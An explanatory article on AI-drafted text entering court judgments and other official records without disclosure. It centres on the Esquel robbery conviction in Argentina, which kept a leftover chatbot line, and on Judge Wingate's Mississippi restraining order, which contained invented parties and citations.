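# AI-drafted text in official records without disclosure

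## How a draft becomes an official record

Official records are documents that public bodies issue, adopt or keep as authoritative, such as judgments, statutes, regulations, court filings and police reports. Judgments, statutes and regulations are also binding records, meaning that they change someone's legal rights or duties by themselves. Since about 2023, the people who prepare these documents have been able to use text from AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, which write prose on request. Often nothing in the finished record shows that anyone used one. The text may be false (it may cite a case that does not exist, for instance), and readers may not know where it came from. A record can have either problem without the other.

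In an early example from England, Lord Justice Birss, a Court of Appeal judge who specialises in intellectual property, told a conference in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph in a judgment. He already knew the answer and had been about to write a paragraph to the same effect. The Independent reported that he took "full personal responsibility" for the text. He did not say which judgment it was, as the law firm Marks & Clerk noted in *Generative AI jolly useful Lord Justice Birss*, so readers of his judgments cannot identify the paragraph.

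AI-drafted text loses most of its history before an official signs it. When a judge copies an assistant's reply into a ruling, the judge leaves out the prompt, so readers cannot see whether the question leaned towards a particular answer. The model's name and version are also missing, though some versions invent things far more often than others. Assistants often add a caveat, such as a suggestion to check the citations, which the judge cuts because it is meant for the user and not the eventual reader. The judge then changes some words and keeps others, and the final text does not show which are which. Information about where a text came from and what people did to it afterwards is called provenance.

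Information about how a draft was produced can also be lost before the draft reaches the signer. In 2025 Judge Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had to explain errors in his decision in *CorMedix*. He wrote in a letter, quoted by the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research "without authorization, without disclosure", and against his chambers' policy.

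### Adoption and the ghostwriting tradition

If a person had drafted Birss's paragraph for him, nobody would have reported it. Law relies on adoption, the act, usually signing or voting, by which a person or body takes responsibility for a text regardless of who drafted it. Legislators vote on bills written by legislative counsel, the legislature's professional drafters. Judges sign opinions that their law clerks wrote. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) says that officially anonymous clerks ghostwrite the vast majority of judicial opinions in the United States, and he compares a judge's chambers to a painter's studio in which the master signs the apprentices' work. Judges also borrow from the parties' filings, from scholars and from one another, sometimes without saying so. Re calls the results "ratified rationalizations", justifications that someone else wrote and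 the judge then endorsed.

Courts have even tolerated text drafted by one of the parties. In the leading American case, *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman sued a North Carolina city that had passed her over for recreation director. The trial judge announced that she had won and asked her lawyers to draft detailed findings. The US Supreme Court disliked the practice, but it said that even findings a judge adopts word for word "are those of the court", and that an appeals court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous. It helped that, according to the opinion (available at FindLaw), the judge had set out his essential findings first, let the city object at length, and then issued findings that differed considerably from the draft. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects this and many similar rulings.

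A judge's signature is not always enough to make copied text acceptable, as cases gathered by LLRX show. One federal appeals court vacated an injunction because the trial judge had not read the findings he entered as his own. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), another refused to extend the *Anderson* rule from findings of fact to a whole opinion that the judge had copied from the winning side, because an opinion should show that the judge worked through the arguments. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), the court objected that copying a brief "disguises the judge's reasons".

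Courts have been looser in practice than these rulings suggest. The Marshall Project's *The Death Penalty Case Where Prosecutors Wrote the Judge's Opinion* (2016) describes an Alabama judge who signed an 89-page order written entirely by the state attorney general's office. The judge signed it within one business day of receiving it and left the word "Proposed" in the title.

When readers see a signature, they trust that someone with authority has read the text, made the decision it records, and will answer for it if it turns out to be wrong, whether or not that person wrote it. The judiciary of England and Wales has applied the same idea to AI. Its announcement of updated guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), quoted Birss, by then its lead judge for AI, on judges' personal responsibility for everything that goes out in their name. The guidance also tells judges that they must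 always read the underlying documents, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the judiciary*.

### What changes when the drafter is a machine

A judge seems to be just as responsible for a signed draft when an AI wrote it as when a clerk did. Birss has said that a judge who blamed AI for citing a nonexistent case would be "obviously ridiculous", as Law360 reported in *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, a column in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, argues more broadly that every objection to AI drafting applies equally to clerks and staff attorneys, whose drafts judges have revised and signed for over a century without anyone calling it an abdication. But adoption works partly because of facts about human drafters, and some of those facts do not hold for an AI assistant.

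A judge can ask a clerk where a quotation came from, or what the clerk left out and why. The clerk remembers, and has a job and a career to lose. An AI assistant will also answer, but its answer is newly generated text that may not match whatever led to the original passage, and nobody can discipline the assistant. Judge Schlegel, in *The Tool Followed My Instructions*, describes a difference in drafting from his own chambers: "The tool followed my instructions. My clerk understood the assignment." A good clerk will sometimes tell a judge that they have asked for the wrong thing. An assistant can be built to do this, but it starts with much less knowledge of the case and the court.

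A lawyer reading a federal opinion also knows that a clerk may have drafted it, and doesn't need a note saying so. There is no such common knowledge about AI. In late 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed 502 randomly chosen federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those had used generative AI in their judicial work, though fewer than one in four did so daily or weekly, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Only 1.8%, or two judges, said they used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, according to Practice Source's *Lawsites Report*. The true share could be much higher, since nearly four in five of the sampled judges did not answer and a judge may not know what an intern has done. A reader can't infer much from these numbers about whether AI drafted a particular order.

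Judges also have some reason not to disclose that they use AI. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, commented on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* how he used AI in an election-law case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that the panel warned against using AI as a substitute for legal judgment and against letting the public perceive that judges outsource their work. A judge could respond to the second warning by giving up AI or by using it without disclosing it.

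When a judge copies from a lawyer's brief, the losing side can compare the opinion with the brief, which is in the court file. That is how the appeals court in *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), another of the cases in LLRX, could tell that a trial judge had taken over about 54 of a brief's 55 pages, including typing errors and references to numbered "Facts" that appeared nowhere in his decision. The comparison also helped the judge, because it showed 94 places where he had changed the text, which satisfied the appeals court that he had read it. When AI drafts the text, the chat log is in somebody's private account, and without it an outsider can't show that the text was copied or that anyone reviewed it carefully.

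Re expects easier drafting to produce far more judicial prose, including explanations for the many rulings that now come with one line or none. He notes that an explanation a machine generates after the fact may have no connection with the real reason for the decision. Reading has not become easier in the same way. Somebody in Alabama had to write those 89 pages, but an AI assistant can produce as many finished-looking pages in minutes. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. One part of the exam was to write a judgment, and the examiners concluded that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Factual correctness averaged 72% across the models, and the accuracy of the legal reasoning fell below 40%. Newer models make fewer mistakes than those of 2025, but a signer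 who finds fewer mistakes may also read less carefully.

### False content and undisclosed origin

Well before chatbots, the Supreme Court of Canada had to treat unacknowledged copying and errors in a judgment as separate problems, in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013). A trial judge had found three doctors, a nurse and a hospital liable for a baby's brain damage. His 368-paragraph judgment reproduced 321 paragraphs of the plaintiffs' closing submissions without acknowledgment. The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that he had thought the case through for himself. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a complaint about copying concerns the fairness of the process, and that the test is whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the evidence and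 the issues. The copying did not show that. The court then considered whether the judgment was correct, found serious errors, and cleared four of the five defendants.

AI text enters court records both with and without disclosure. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a restraining order that named parties who had never been in the case and quoted phrases that do not appear in the disputed statute. He later explained that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which was docketed without the usual review (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). In *Ross*, by contrast, judges of the District of Columbia's highest court openly included ChatGPT's responses in both the majority and dissenting opinions as they argued over whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. *Generative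 Gap Filling* (2026), a law article that discusses the case, urges judges who try such tools to be candid about them.

| | Readers can see that AI was involved | Readers cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| False content | Judgments that models wrote for the Polish exam, presented as machine-written and full of errors (*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*); a test, not an official record | The Mississippi restraining order (Robinson) |
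| No known false content | The ChatGPT queries in *Ross* (*Generative Gap Filling*) | Birss's paragraph (The Independent) |

A label on the Mississippi order would have warned readers without removing the invented parties. A careful check would have caught those, but readers still wouldn't have known that Perplexity was used. If Birss was right about the law, a check of his paragraph would find no errors, and the only remaining question is whether readers were owed disclosure. Someone who thinks a judge's adoption of the text settles everything will say no. There is a stronger case for disclosure if an opinion is taken as evidence of the judge's own reasoning, as the court in *Bright* took it.

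UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes some American judges who order lawyers to declare their use of AI. It also describes others who impose a verification duty, which requires checking a document's content whether or not anyone must disclose how it was written.

### How origin comes to light

There are four main ways to learn that AI helped write a record. The simplest is disclosure, a human-readable statement that someone used AI to prepare the document. Disclosure depends on a person who knows that AI was used and is willing to say so.

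Chat residue can reveal AI drafting without anyone's cooperation. It consists of words an assistant addressed to its user that the user accidentally left in the finished document, as happened in a criminal conviction from Esquel, Argentina.

AI-text detectors are programs that estimate from style alone whether a machine wrote a text. They miss some AI-written texts and wrongly mark some human-written texts as AI-written. The share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly marks, called the false positive rate, is the more worrying error rate for anyone accused of using AI.

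The last category is machine-readable marks, which the AI's developer or other software adds. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with a secret key can detect. File metadata is information stored with a file, such as its author, its dates and the software that made it. Content Credentials, which follow a technical standard called C2PA, are a stronger form of metadata that records provenance and has a cryptographic signature, so that later tampering can be detected. Metadata is lost when a user pastes a paragraph from a chat window into a court's template, but a watermark stays in the text, at least until somebody rewrites it.

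### What an assistant can tell about a draft's destination

An assistant works from the user's messages, any attached files, and any instructions from the company whose product it runs in. It usually cannot see what happens after the user copies the reply. Birss, by his own account, asked for a summary of an area of law. A student or a journalist could have typed the same words, and nothing in them indicated that he was writing a judgment.

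Other requests contain more clues about where the draft will go. Suppose a user uploads a complaint and asks for a temporary restraining order in the court's format, with the case number at the top and a line for the judge's signature. The draft is probably going to a court. But the user might be a clerk, a lawyer preparing a proposed order for the judge to consider, or a law student completing an exercise, and the document would look much the same in each case. Sometimes the product makes the purpose clear, since a company that sells police departments a tool for writing reports can say so in its instructions to the model. An assistant that works inside a word processor, or that can file documents itself, may have access to the whole record.

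Even if an assistant correctly guesses where a draft will end up, it will rarely have information about who will sign it, whether that person will read it closely, or how much of it will survive editing. It may also lack the local rule on disclosure. Judge Neals's chambers had banned generative AI for legal research, and ChatGPT had no way to detect the ban unless the intern mentioned it. An assistant therefore has to choose, mostly from the wording of the request, whether to help silently, flag the issue to the user, annotate the draft or refuse.

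## The Esquel conviction with a chatbot's reply left in the text

On 17 November 2023 someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, went in and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. On 4 June 2025 Carlos Richeri, a criminal judge sitting alone, convicted Raúl Payalef of simple robbery, which in Argentine law includes theft by breaking in, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. On the fourth page of the written judgment, on the line above point IV, Richeri had left a sentence from an AI assistant's reply to him: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste:". Three appeal judges noticed the line and quoted it in the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025).

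Point IV dealt with the main evidence against Payalef, video from cameras at three addresses near the flat. It showed a grey Renault Clio and a man in blue overalls and dark glasses. A police inspector testified that he recognised Payalef. A forensic expert could not make a full comparison from the images but found strong similarities. The defence lawyer called three witnesses, including Payalef's nephew, to say that Payalef had been working near another town that day. The lawyer also argued that a resemblance proved little in Esquel, where many people share Payalef's Mapuche ancestry.

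The lawyer wanted the footage excluded because he had not seen formal records of how the police extracted it, and the expert's report excluded because it was dated five days after the examination date given to the defence. In point IV, Richeri rejected both objections, mainly because the defence had not shown that either problem harmed its case.

Richeri had served on a specialist cybercrime team as a prosecutor and taught courses on digital evidence, according to La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025). Two months before the conviction, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia de Chubut, had approved its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) in Acuerdo Plenario 5435/2025. The directives let judges and court staff use generative AI for tasks such as drafting and summarising, but trained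 professionals must review all output before it enters a case. Users must also protect confidential data, including by anonymising it, and may never delegate a judicial decision to an automated system. The directives do not expressly require a judge to disclose AI use in a judgment, and they set no penalty for breaking the rules.

### What the leftover sentence proves

The leftover chatbot reply is strong evidence that Richeri used an AI assistant for point IV. Judge Zacchino, one of the three appeal judges, rejected the possibility that a human subordinate wrote the line, because Richeri had no such subordinate and the "neutral" Spanish was typical of AI assistants. An Argentine would normally write *tenés* for "you have", but the line has *tienes*. The wording also suggests that the user asked for a version without citations that could go straight into the document.

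It is much less clear who did the legal reasoning. "Re-edited" implies an earlier version, but Richeri could have written it himself and asked for a tidier one, or the assistant could have produced it a few messages before. "Without citations" is ambiguous too. Judge Dal Verme, also on the panel, thought Richeri might have wanted to hide his sources to make the text look like his own. But assistants that work from uploaded files often attach source markers to their sentences, and a judge might reasonably want those removed.

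The leftover line also shows that nobody proofread it properly before Richeri signed. In *Copiar y pegar*, the Argentine legal scholar Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) goes further, arguing that the line demonstrates a complete lack of critical control and that Richeri did not read the whole text he was signing. Richeri may not have read the whole text, but one stray line can't establish a complete lack of critical control. He could have read the reply carefully in the chat window and then pasted it in with its opening sentence attached.

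The rest of point IV gives some further grounds for suspicion. At the end, Richeri accepts the footage and the report for an assessment that he "developed in the following pages". The past tense suggests that he weighed the evidence before deciding whether he could use it. Judge Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion on appeal, objected that this was the wrong order. An AI assistant asked to redo one section of a finished judgment could easily produce such a sentence, but so could a judge who wrote his sections out of order.

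Point IV also describes the video as evidence "presented and reproduced", although the prosecutors never played it at the trial. The error matters because the defence was complaining that Richeri had convicted Payalef on footage he had not watched. Zacchino pointed it out in a footnote but did not base the annulment on it. Nothing in the judgment shows whether the assistant or Richeri introduced the error.

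### Why the appeal chamber annulled the conviction

Payalef's lawyer had appealed over the evidence and the sentence, without mentioning AI. The appeal judges found the residue when they looked up Richeri's answers to the evidence objections. On 15 October 2025 they annulled the conviction unanimously and of their own motion, meaning that neither side had asked them to do so on this ground. They wrote separate opinions, which share an argument along these lines:

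1. The provincial constitution requires judges to give logical and legal reasons for their decisions. Under the code of criminal procedure, dogmatic assertions do not count as reasons.
2. The reasons must come from the judge whom the law appointed to hear the case, a guarantee that Argentine lawyers call the "natural judge". The code forbids judges to delegate judicial functions to subordinates, and the directives forbid them to delegate decisions to AI.
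3. Richeri's judgment does not identify the assistant, his instructions to it, the case data he gave it or the words that are his own. Neither the parties nor an appeal court can tell whether the assistant polished his reasoning or supplied it.
4. Reasons of unknown origin are no better than a bare assertion, however adequate they look, so a conviction cannot rest on them.

The judges did not consider the use of AI enough in itself to void the judgment. Zacchino accepted that the directives allow it and that the leftover sentence alone would not be enough either. He was troubled that, although Richeri's decision might well have had reasons behind it, the court could not check where they came from or whether they were valid. Dal Verme gave the example of Payalef's earlier conviction for a property crime. If the assistant had that information, it could have biased the assistant's answer on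 whether the evidence was admissible, and the defence would have had no way to find out. Dal Verme also checked the record of Richeri's spoken verdict for an independent explanation and found only a passing mention of the two objections.

The weak point is the fourth step. A court can assess much of point IV without knowing who wrote it, because it can consult the law on whether a defendant must show harm from a missing extraction record and check the trial record to see whether the prosecutors played the video. The text's origin matters to whether Richeri himself decided these things. The chamber suspected that he had not, but made no finding. Estefanía wrote of a "probability" that he had delegated the decision, and Dal Verme said that the judges could not know. None of the three opinions mentions asking Richeri.

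The directives also gave the chamber less support than it claimed. Estefanía held that the principles of transparency and supervision obliged Richeri to record his AI use in the judgment, but the directives mention transparency only as a general aim. She also found that he had failed to protect people's identities, because point IV named participants in the trial. It is reasonable to suspect this given how much he seems to have pasted, but names in the finished text don't prove that he typed them into the assistant. Zacchino was more careful and said only that Richeri had broken the rules if he had entered personal data.

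The chamber ordered a new trial before a different judge. It barred the prosecutors from showing the video at the retrial because they had failed to play it the first time, and it referred Richeri's conduct to the Superior Tribunal. Estefanía admitted that without the leftover sentence the judges would never have discovered that Richeri had used AI.

### Why the Superior Tribunal reversed the annulment

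Two prosecutors took the case to the Superior Tribunal de Justicia de Chubut, which had issued the directives. The court reversed the annulment on 13 March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*.

The tribunal began with the code of criminal procedure, which allows a court to annul a decision only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. Conjecture or uncertainty about how a judge prepared the decision does not meet that standard.

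The tribunal then said that a judge's stated reasons must be rational, sufficient and consistent, and that an appeal court may review whether they are. The judge's deliberation, however, is secret. The tribunal counted as deliberation everything a judge does to reach a view, including reading scholarship, consulting precedents and using support tools, "technological or not". It therefore concluded that a judge has no duty to document those tools. In its view, having to account for every source used or discarded would threaten judicial independence.

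The tribunal confirmed that the directives bind judges and that following them is a duty of office. But they regulate conduct, and breaking them does not by itself void a judgment. The chamber could not reconstruct how Richeri wrote point IV, but this did not prove that a machine had replaced his judgment or that Payalef's defence had suffered. The chamber should therefore have accepted the reasons as Richeri's own and reviewed them.

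The tribunal had good grounds for its view of the directives, since it wrote them and they contain no rule of annulment. Its account of deliberation is less convincing. A judge who draws on a treatise still has to work out how it applies to the case. An AI assistant can write the finished reasons, and when it does, the text is much weaker evidence that the judge deliberated. Secrecy protects a judge's thinking from outside pressure, and it seems a stretch to use it to block questions about whether the judge did the thinking. The tribunal insisted that human control over AI must be "real, critical and prior" to the decision, but it left appeal courts almost no way to check whether a judge had exercised that control.

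The tribunal also found no concrete harm, but it did not discuss the mistaken statement about the video. It may have left that for the next stage, because it sent the case back to the chamber for new judges to decide the defence's original objections. Those judges are bound by the tribunal's ruling on AI. No newspaper appears to have reported their decision by early December 2026. For now, Payalef's conviction is back in place, though it is not final.

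The reversal did not settle the chamber's disciplinary referral of Richeri, as Giammalva Bonfigli points out. Three lawyers also accused him of poor performance in a complaint to the Council of the Magistracy, which handles complaints against judges. The council closed that complaint in November 2026 after its investigator found no basis for removal proceedings or any other sanction, according to Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026). The newspaper's summary does not link the complaint to the Payalef judgment. Richeri was still hearing cases in September 2026, when he attached a plain-language letter to a judgment to explain it to a child victim, according to Guajardo's *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso* (2026). He had also promised plain language in the Payalef judgment, so that the accused could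 understand how he reached his decision and challenge it.

### A sound judgment that the judge never read

Suppose a judge uploads a case file, asks an AI assistant for a judgment and signs the result without reading it. By luck, every fact is accurate and every legal step is correct. A careful judge would have reached the same result for the same reasons.

Under the Superior Tribunal's approach, this judgment would probably stand, because the stated reasons are sound and the accused can't point to a mistake that hurt him. He might argue that nobody with authority judged him, so he lost a constitutional guarantee even if the text is flawless. The tribunal left some room for this argument, because it held only that missing documentation does not by itself prove that a machine replaced the judge. But the accused would need other proof, and the judge does not have to say which tools and materials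 went into the decision. Unless the judge confessed or someone leaked the chat log, the accused would have very little evidence.

The chamber would annul the judgment if it noticed signs of undocumented AI use, but if the judge had deleted the assistant's opening line, it would see an ordinary, well-reasoned ruling and uphold it. If the judge had disclosed the tool and attached the whole conversation, the chamber could trace every sentence but still not know whether the judge had read any of them. The chamber would also wrongly annul a judgment if the judge had checked every argument in an AI draft but kept no record and overlooked one leftover line of the chatbot's reply.

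The unread judgment is defective even though its reasons are sound, because the judge adopted a decision that nobody with authority had made. This counts against the Superior Tribunal's near-exclusive focus on the written reasons. But the chamber's argument still fails, because a judge may have made a decision himself without leaving a record of how he drafted it. Annulling a judgment because of that uncertainty also puts the victims and witnesses through another trial and makes the accused wait longer for an answer.

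A better test for the example would be the one from *Cojocaru*, which is whether a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the case. A log showing a single prompt, followed a minute later by a signature on a long judgment, ought to meet that test. The chatbot reply left in Richeri's judgment probably would not, although it would justify asking him what he had done.

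Nobody knows how often judges sign AI drafts without reading them, but some courts now produce such drafts in large numbers. In the neighbouring province of Río Negro, the administrative courts used AI assistance for 3,461 of the 4,373 rulings they issued in the first half of 2026, according to BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026). Judges there remain responsible for the final decision. The figure doesn't show how closely they read the drafts, and with so many rulings, an appeal court would struggle to find out by looking for chatbot replies left in the text.

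### Making the judge's review checkable

Giammalva Bonfigli criticises the chamber for relying on the guarantee of a natural judge. Nobody seriously argues that clerks' drafting violates that guarantee, although some judges sign the drafts unread. He thinks the test should be whether others can verify that the judge critically reviewed the text, not who or what wrote it.

By this standard the chamber's method is unreliable, because it detects delegation only when someone forgets to delete the traces. Giammalva Bonfigli finds a different weakness in a Colombian case, T-323/2024, about whether an autistic boy's family had to contribute to the cost of his therapy. The appeal judge ruled for the family and included his questions to ChatGPT, with its answers, in the judgment. When Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case, he told it that he had made his decision before consulting the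 tool. The court accepted this and allowed the use of AI. As Giammalva Bonfigli observes, any judge could say the same and nobody could check. The disclosure was still useful, because the parties could see which information had come from ChatGPT and contest it.

He proposes that judges keep a record of the tool, their prompts and its replies, check the content, and tell the parties that they used AI. They would also anonymise any data sent to outside systems and sign a declaration adopting the reasoning as their own. He concedes that the declaration would not prove that a judge had reviewed anything. It would only establish who is responsible for the text. The record would be better evidence of review, because an appeal court could compare it with the judgment to see what the judge had changed, as the American court in *Andre* did with a lawyer's brief. A judge who changed nothing might have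 agreed with the draft, but the court would have good reason to ask whether the judge had reviewed it.

After the Superior Tribunal's ruling, judges in Chubut have no duty to keep such a record. La Pampa province has gone further on disclosure: its highest court approved a protocol that requires judges and officials to identify documents prepared with AI assistance, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (2026). Like the Chubut tribunal, a criminal appeal court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, looked for concrete harm in an August 2026 case where a lawyer had left fragments of an AI chat in an appeal. It held that AI use is not an independent ground for annulment and that the consequences depend on the merits of the appeal and on actual harm, as Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported. If courts in La Pampa take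 the same view, an unlabelled AI-drafted judgment there could break the protocol and still be valid.

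## The Mississippi restraining order with invented parties and quotations

Lawyers in Mississippi saw within two days that much of Judge Wingate's restraining order was invented, but it took three months and a letter from a senator to establish that his chambers had used AI. The Esquel appeal judges, by contrast, had good evidence of AI drafting but only one small factual error.

The case is about House Bill 1193, which Mississippi passed in April 2025. It bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training or keeping diversity offices, and it restricts teaching on a list of "divisive concepts" about race, sex and related subjects. Schools that keep breaking it can lose state funding. In June a group of teachers, students, parents and organisations sued, arguing that the law was too vague and violated their right to free speech. On 20 July Wingate, who was 78 and had been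 a federal judge since 1985, granted them a temporary restraining order, which blocks an action until the court can hold a hearing.

### What the order invented

The order named eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. It listed two state education officials as defendants, though nobody had sued them in those roles. It quoted four phrases from House Bill 1193, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", that do not appear in the law. It cited declarations, which are written witness statements, from four people who are not in the court file and may not exist. It also said, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) gives the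 full list from the Fifth Circuit's opinion.

Most of these inventions are plausible. The library association is a real organisation that might well have sued, and many people would expect such a law to contain the phrase "critical race theory". A reader who knew the subject would have noticed little wrong without checking the complaint and the statute, but the state's lawyers knew both documents well.

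Wrong names make it unclear whom an order protects and whom it binds, but a court can correct them without reconsidering its decision. The errors about the declarations and the cancelled programmes were more serious because they bore on the decision itself. Plaintiffs can get a restraining order only if they show that they will otherwise suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair, and programmes already cancelled because of the law would be evidence of such harm.

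### The replacement and the missing original

On 22 July the state asked Wingate to clarify the order, and the plaintiffs did not object. The next day his chambers removed it from the docket, the court's public list of filings, and posted a corrected version. The new version was stamped as filed on 20 July, although Wingate had signed it on 22 July, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The court told the lawyers in a notice that the original had contained "clerical errors referencing improper parties and factual allegations". The law firm Ropes & Gray, which keeps a list of court rulings and orders on AI, quotes the notice.

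The corrected order still cited an invented case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Vance and Bose (2025), in *AI ruling?*, reported on 28 July that they had searched for the case without finding it. In its motion, as Ropes & Gray quotes it, the state objected to the parties, the allegations, the quoted phrases and the declarations, but not to *Cousins*. Whoever corrected the order seems to have fixed only the errors the state listed. The citation was still in the order when the Fifth Circuit reviewed the Mississippi case more than a year later.

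The state then asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket and explain the errors. *Did federal judge use AI to write order?* (Vance and Bose, 2025) reported that the state expected an appeal and argued that the appeals court would need "a complete and accurate record". Wingate refused on 1 August, writing that "no further explanation is warranted". He relied on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows courts to correct clerical mistakes and errors from oversight or omission. He also held that a court need not "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected".

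A clerical mistake is normally a slip in writing down what the judge decided, such as a wrong date. Naming four witnesses who may not exist is hard to describe that way. Wingate later said that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, rather than an error in the core legal reasoning. By that definition, almost anything an AI tool makes up would count as clerical, so long as the judge stood by the result.

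In an October 2025 letter, Wingate (2025) eventually gave a better reason for removing the original order. He said that leaving a flawed order on the docket might confuse people, and that litigants without lawyers might cite it. But the state had asked him to restore it as a superseded order, and labeling it that way would have warned those readers. He also noted that the docket entry recorded the replacement, that the clerk's office would keep a copy under its retention rules, and that no policy required courts to mark a corrected opinion as substantively altered. Still, someone who looked up the docket entry would learn that the order had changed but couldn't see how.

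The original remained publicly available only because the state's lawyers had kept a copy and attached it to a later motion. Robinson reports that the Fifth Circuit said it was "grateful" and "lucky" that they had. Otherwise, the appeal judges might have seen only the replacement, with its single fake citation. The original had also been a binding record for three days, and anyone who relied on it then had a good reason to want the text kept.

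### Wingate's account of the errors

In July 2025 outside experts suspected AI but would not say for certain that it had been used. Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, told Vance and Bose that things that "sounded real but weren't actually real" were the hallmark of AI use in a judge's chambers. He added, "But I can't prove it and I don't know that anyone can." Christina Frohock of the University of Miami predicted that nobody would find out unless an appeals court demanded an answer.

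Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, was the first to get an answer. On 6 October he wrote to Wingate and to Judge Neals in New Jersey to ask whether they or their staff had used generative AI on their faulty rulings, and whether anyone had typed non-public case information into it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley scrutinizes federal judges apparent AI use in drafting error ridden rulings*.

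Wingate answered on 21 October that the clerk had used Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket, and had not entered anything confidential. He said someone had mistakenly posted the early draft without several levels of review, including a software check of the citations. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

Wingate's account explains how unchecked text reached the public, but parts of it are puzzling. The clerk was using Perplexity to summarise the docket, which is where a reader would check who the parties are and which declarations they have filed. It is also hard to see why *Cousins*, a case that does not exist, remained in the replacement order. If the only problem was that an early draft had skipped the usual checks, the replacement should have gone through them, and a citation check should have caught the error.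 Wingate did not mention *Cousins* in his letter, although the press had questioned it almost three months earlier. He also did not say whether he had read the original order before it was issued in his name. If he had not, the state spent three days under an order that a judge had adopted only formally.

Wingate's letter does not include the clerk's prompts or Perplexity's replies, so the evidence that the tool produced any particular invention is circumstantial. It is still strong, because clerks rarely make up witnesses. But people also make mistakes without AI. The letter twice gives the wrong year in the case number, 21 instead of 25, and that error doesn't suggest AI use.

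He also described new checks in his chambers. A second law clerk must review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule would have caught the citation to *Cousins*, because staff could not have printed a case that does not exist. It would not have caught the invented plaintiffs, declarations or statutory phrases. To catch those, he depends on the second clerk comparing the draft with the case file and the law.

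### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

Later in August 2025, Wingate granted the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction, which blocked the disputed parts of the law until a final ruling. The state appealed. A year later, the Fifth Circuit told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over the case because of the AI errors (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

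At the hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, agreed that the errors were serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order. Judge Jerry Smith asked whether anyone could be confident that the nonexistent names and statements "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning", according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Serious matter 5th Circuit weighs reassignment after judge used AI to draft* (2026).

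Wingate sided with the plaintiffs again in August, when he granted the injunction. McDuff could cite this, but it is only weak evidence that the invented parties and quotations made no difference in July, because a judge who has already ruled for one side, on facts he believed at the time, may find it easy to do so again.

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Smith's opinion, which Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined, called the proceedings "a botch job" and accused Wingate of "issuing sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Both judges also thought he had misread Supreme Court precedent. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. There is little to support the suggestion that AI did so. Wingate described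 Perplexity as a tool for summarising the docket, and nobody has shown that it contributed to the injunction's legal reasoning.

Appeals courts seldom take a case away from a judge. The Fifth Circuit has used two tests for doing so. Under the stricter test, the court considers whether the judge would have substantial difficulty putting aside views the appeals court has found wrong, whether reassigning the case is advisable to preserve the appearance of justice, and whether reassignment would waste more effort than it is worth. The more lenient test is whether the facts might reasonably cause an objective observer to question the judge's impartiality. The panel found that the case met both tests, according to Arrington.

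The panel vacated an injunction issued after the July order, which had contained the worst inventions. The AI errors are therefore more relevant to who should hear the case next than to whether the injunction was right. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the opinion's last paragraph, which vacates the injunction, sends the case back and reassigns it, so only two judges joined the criticism of Wingate.

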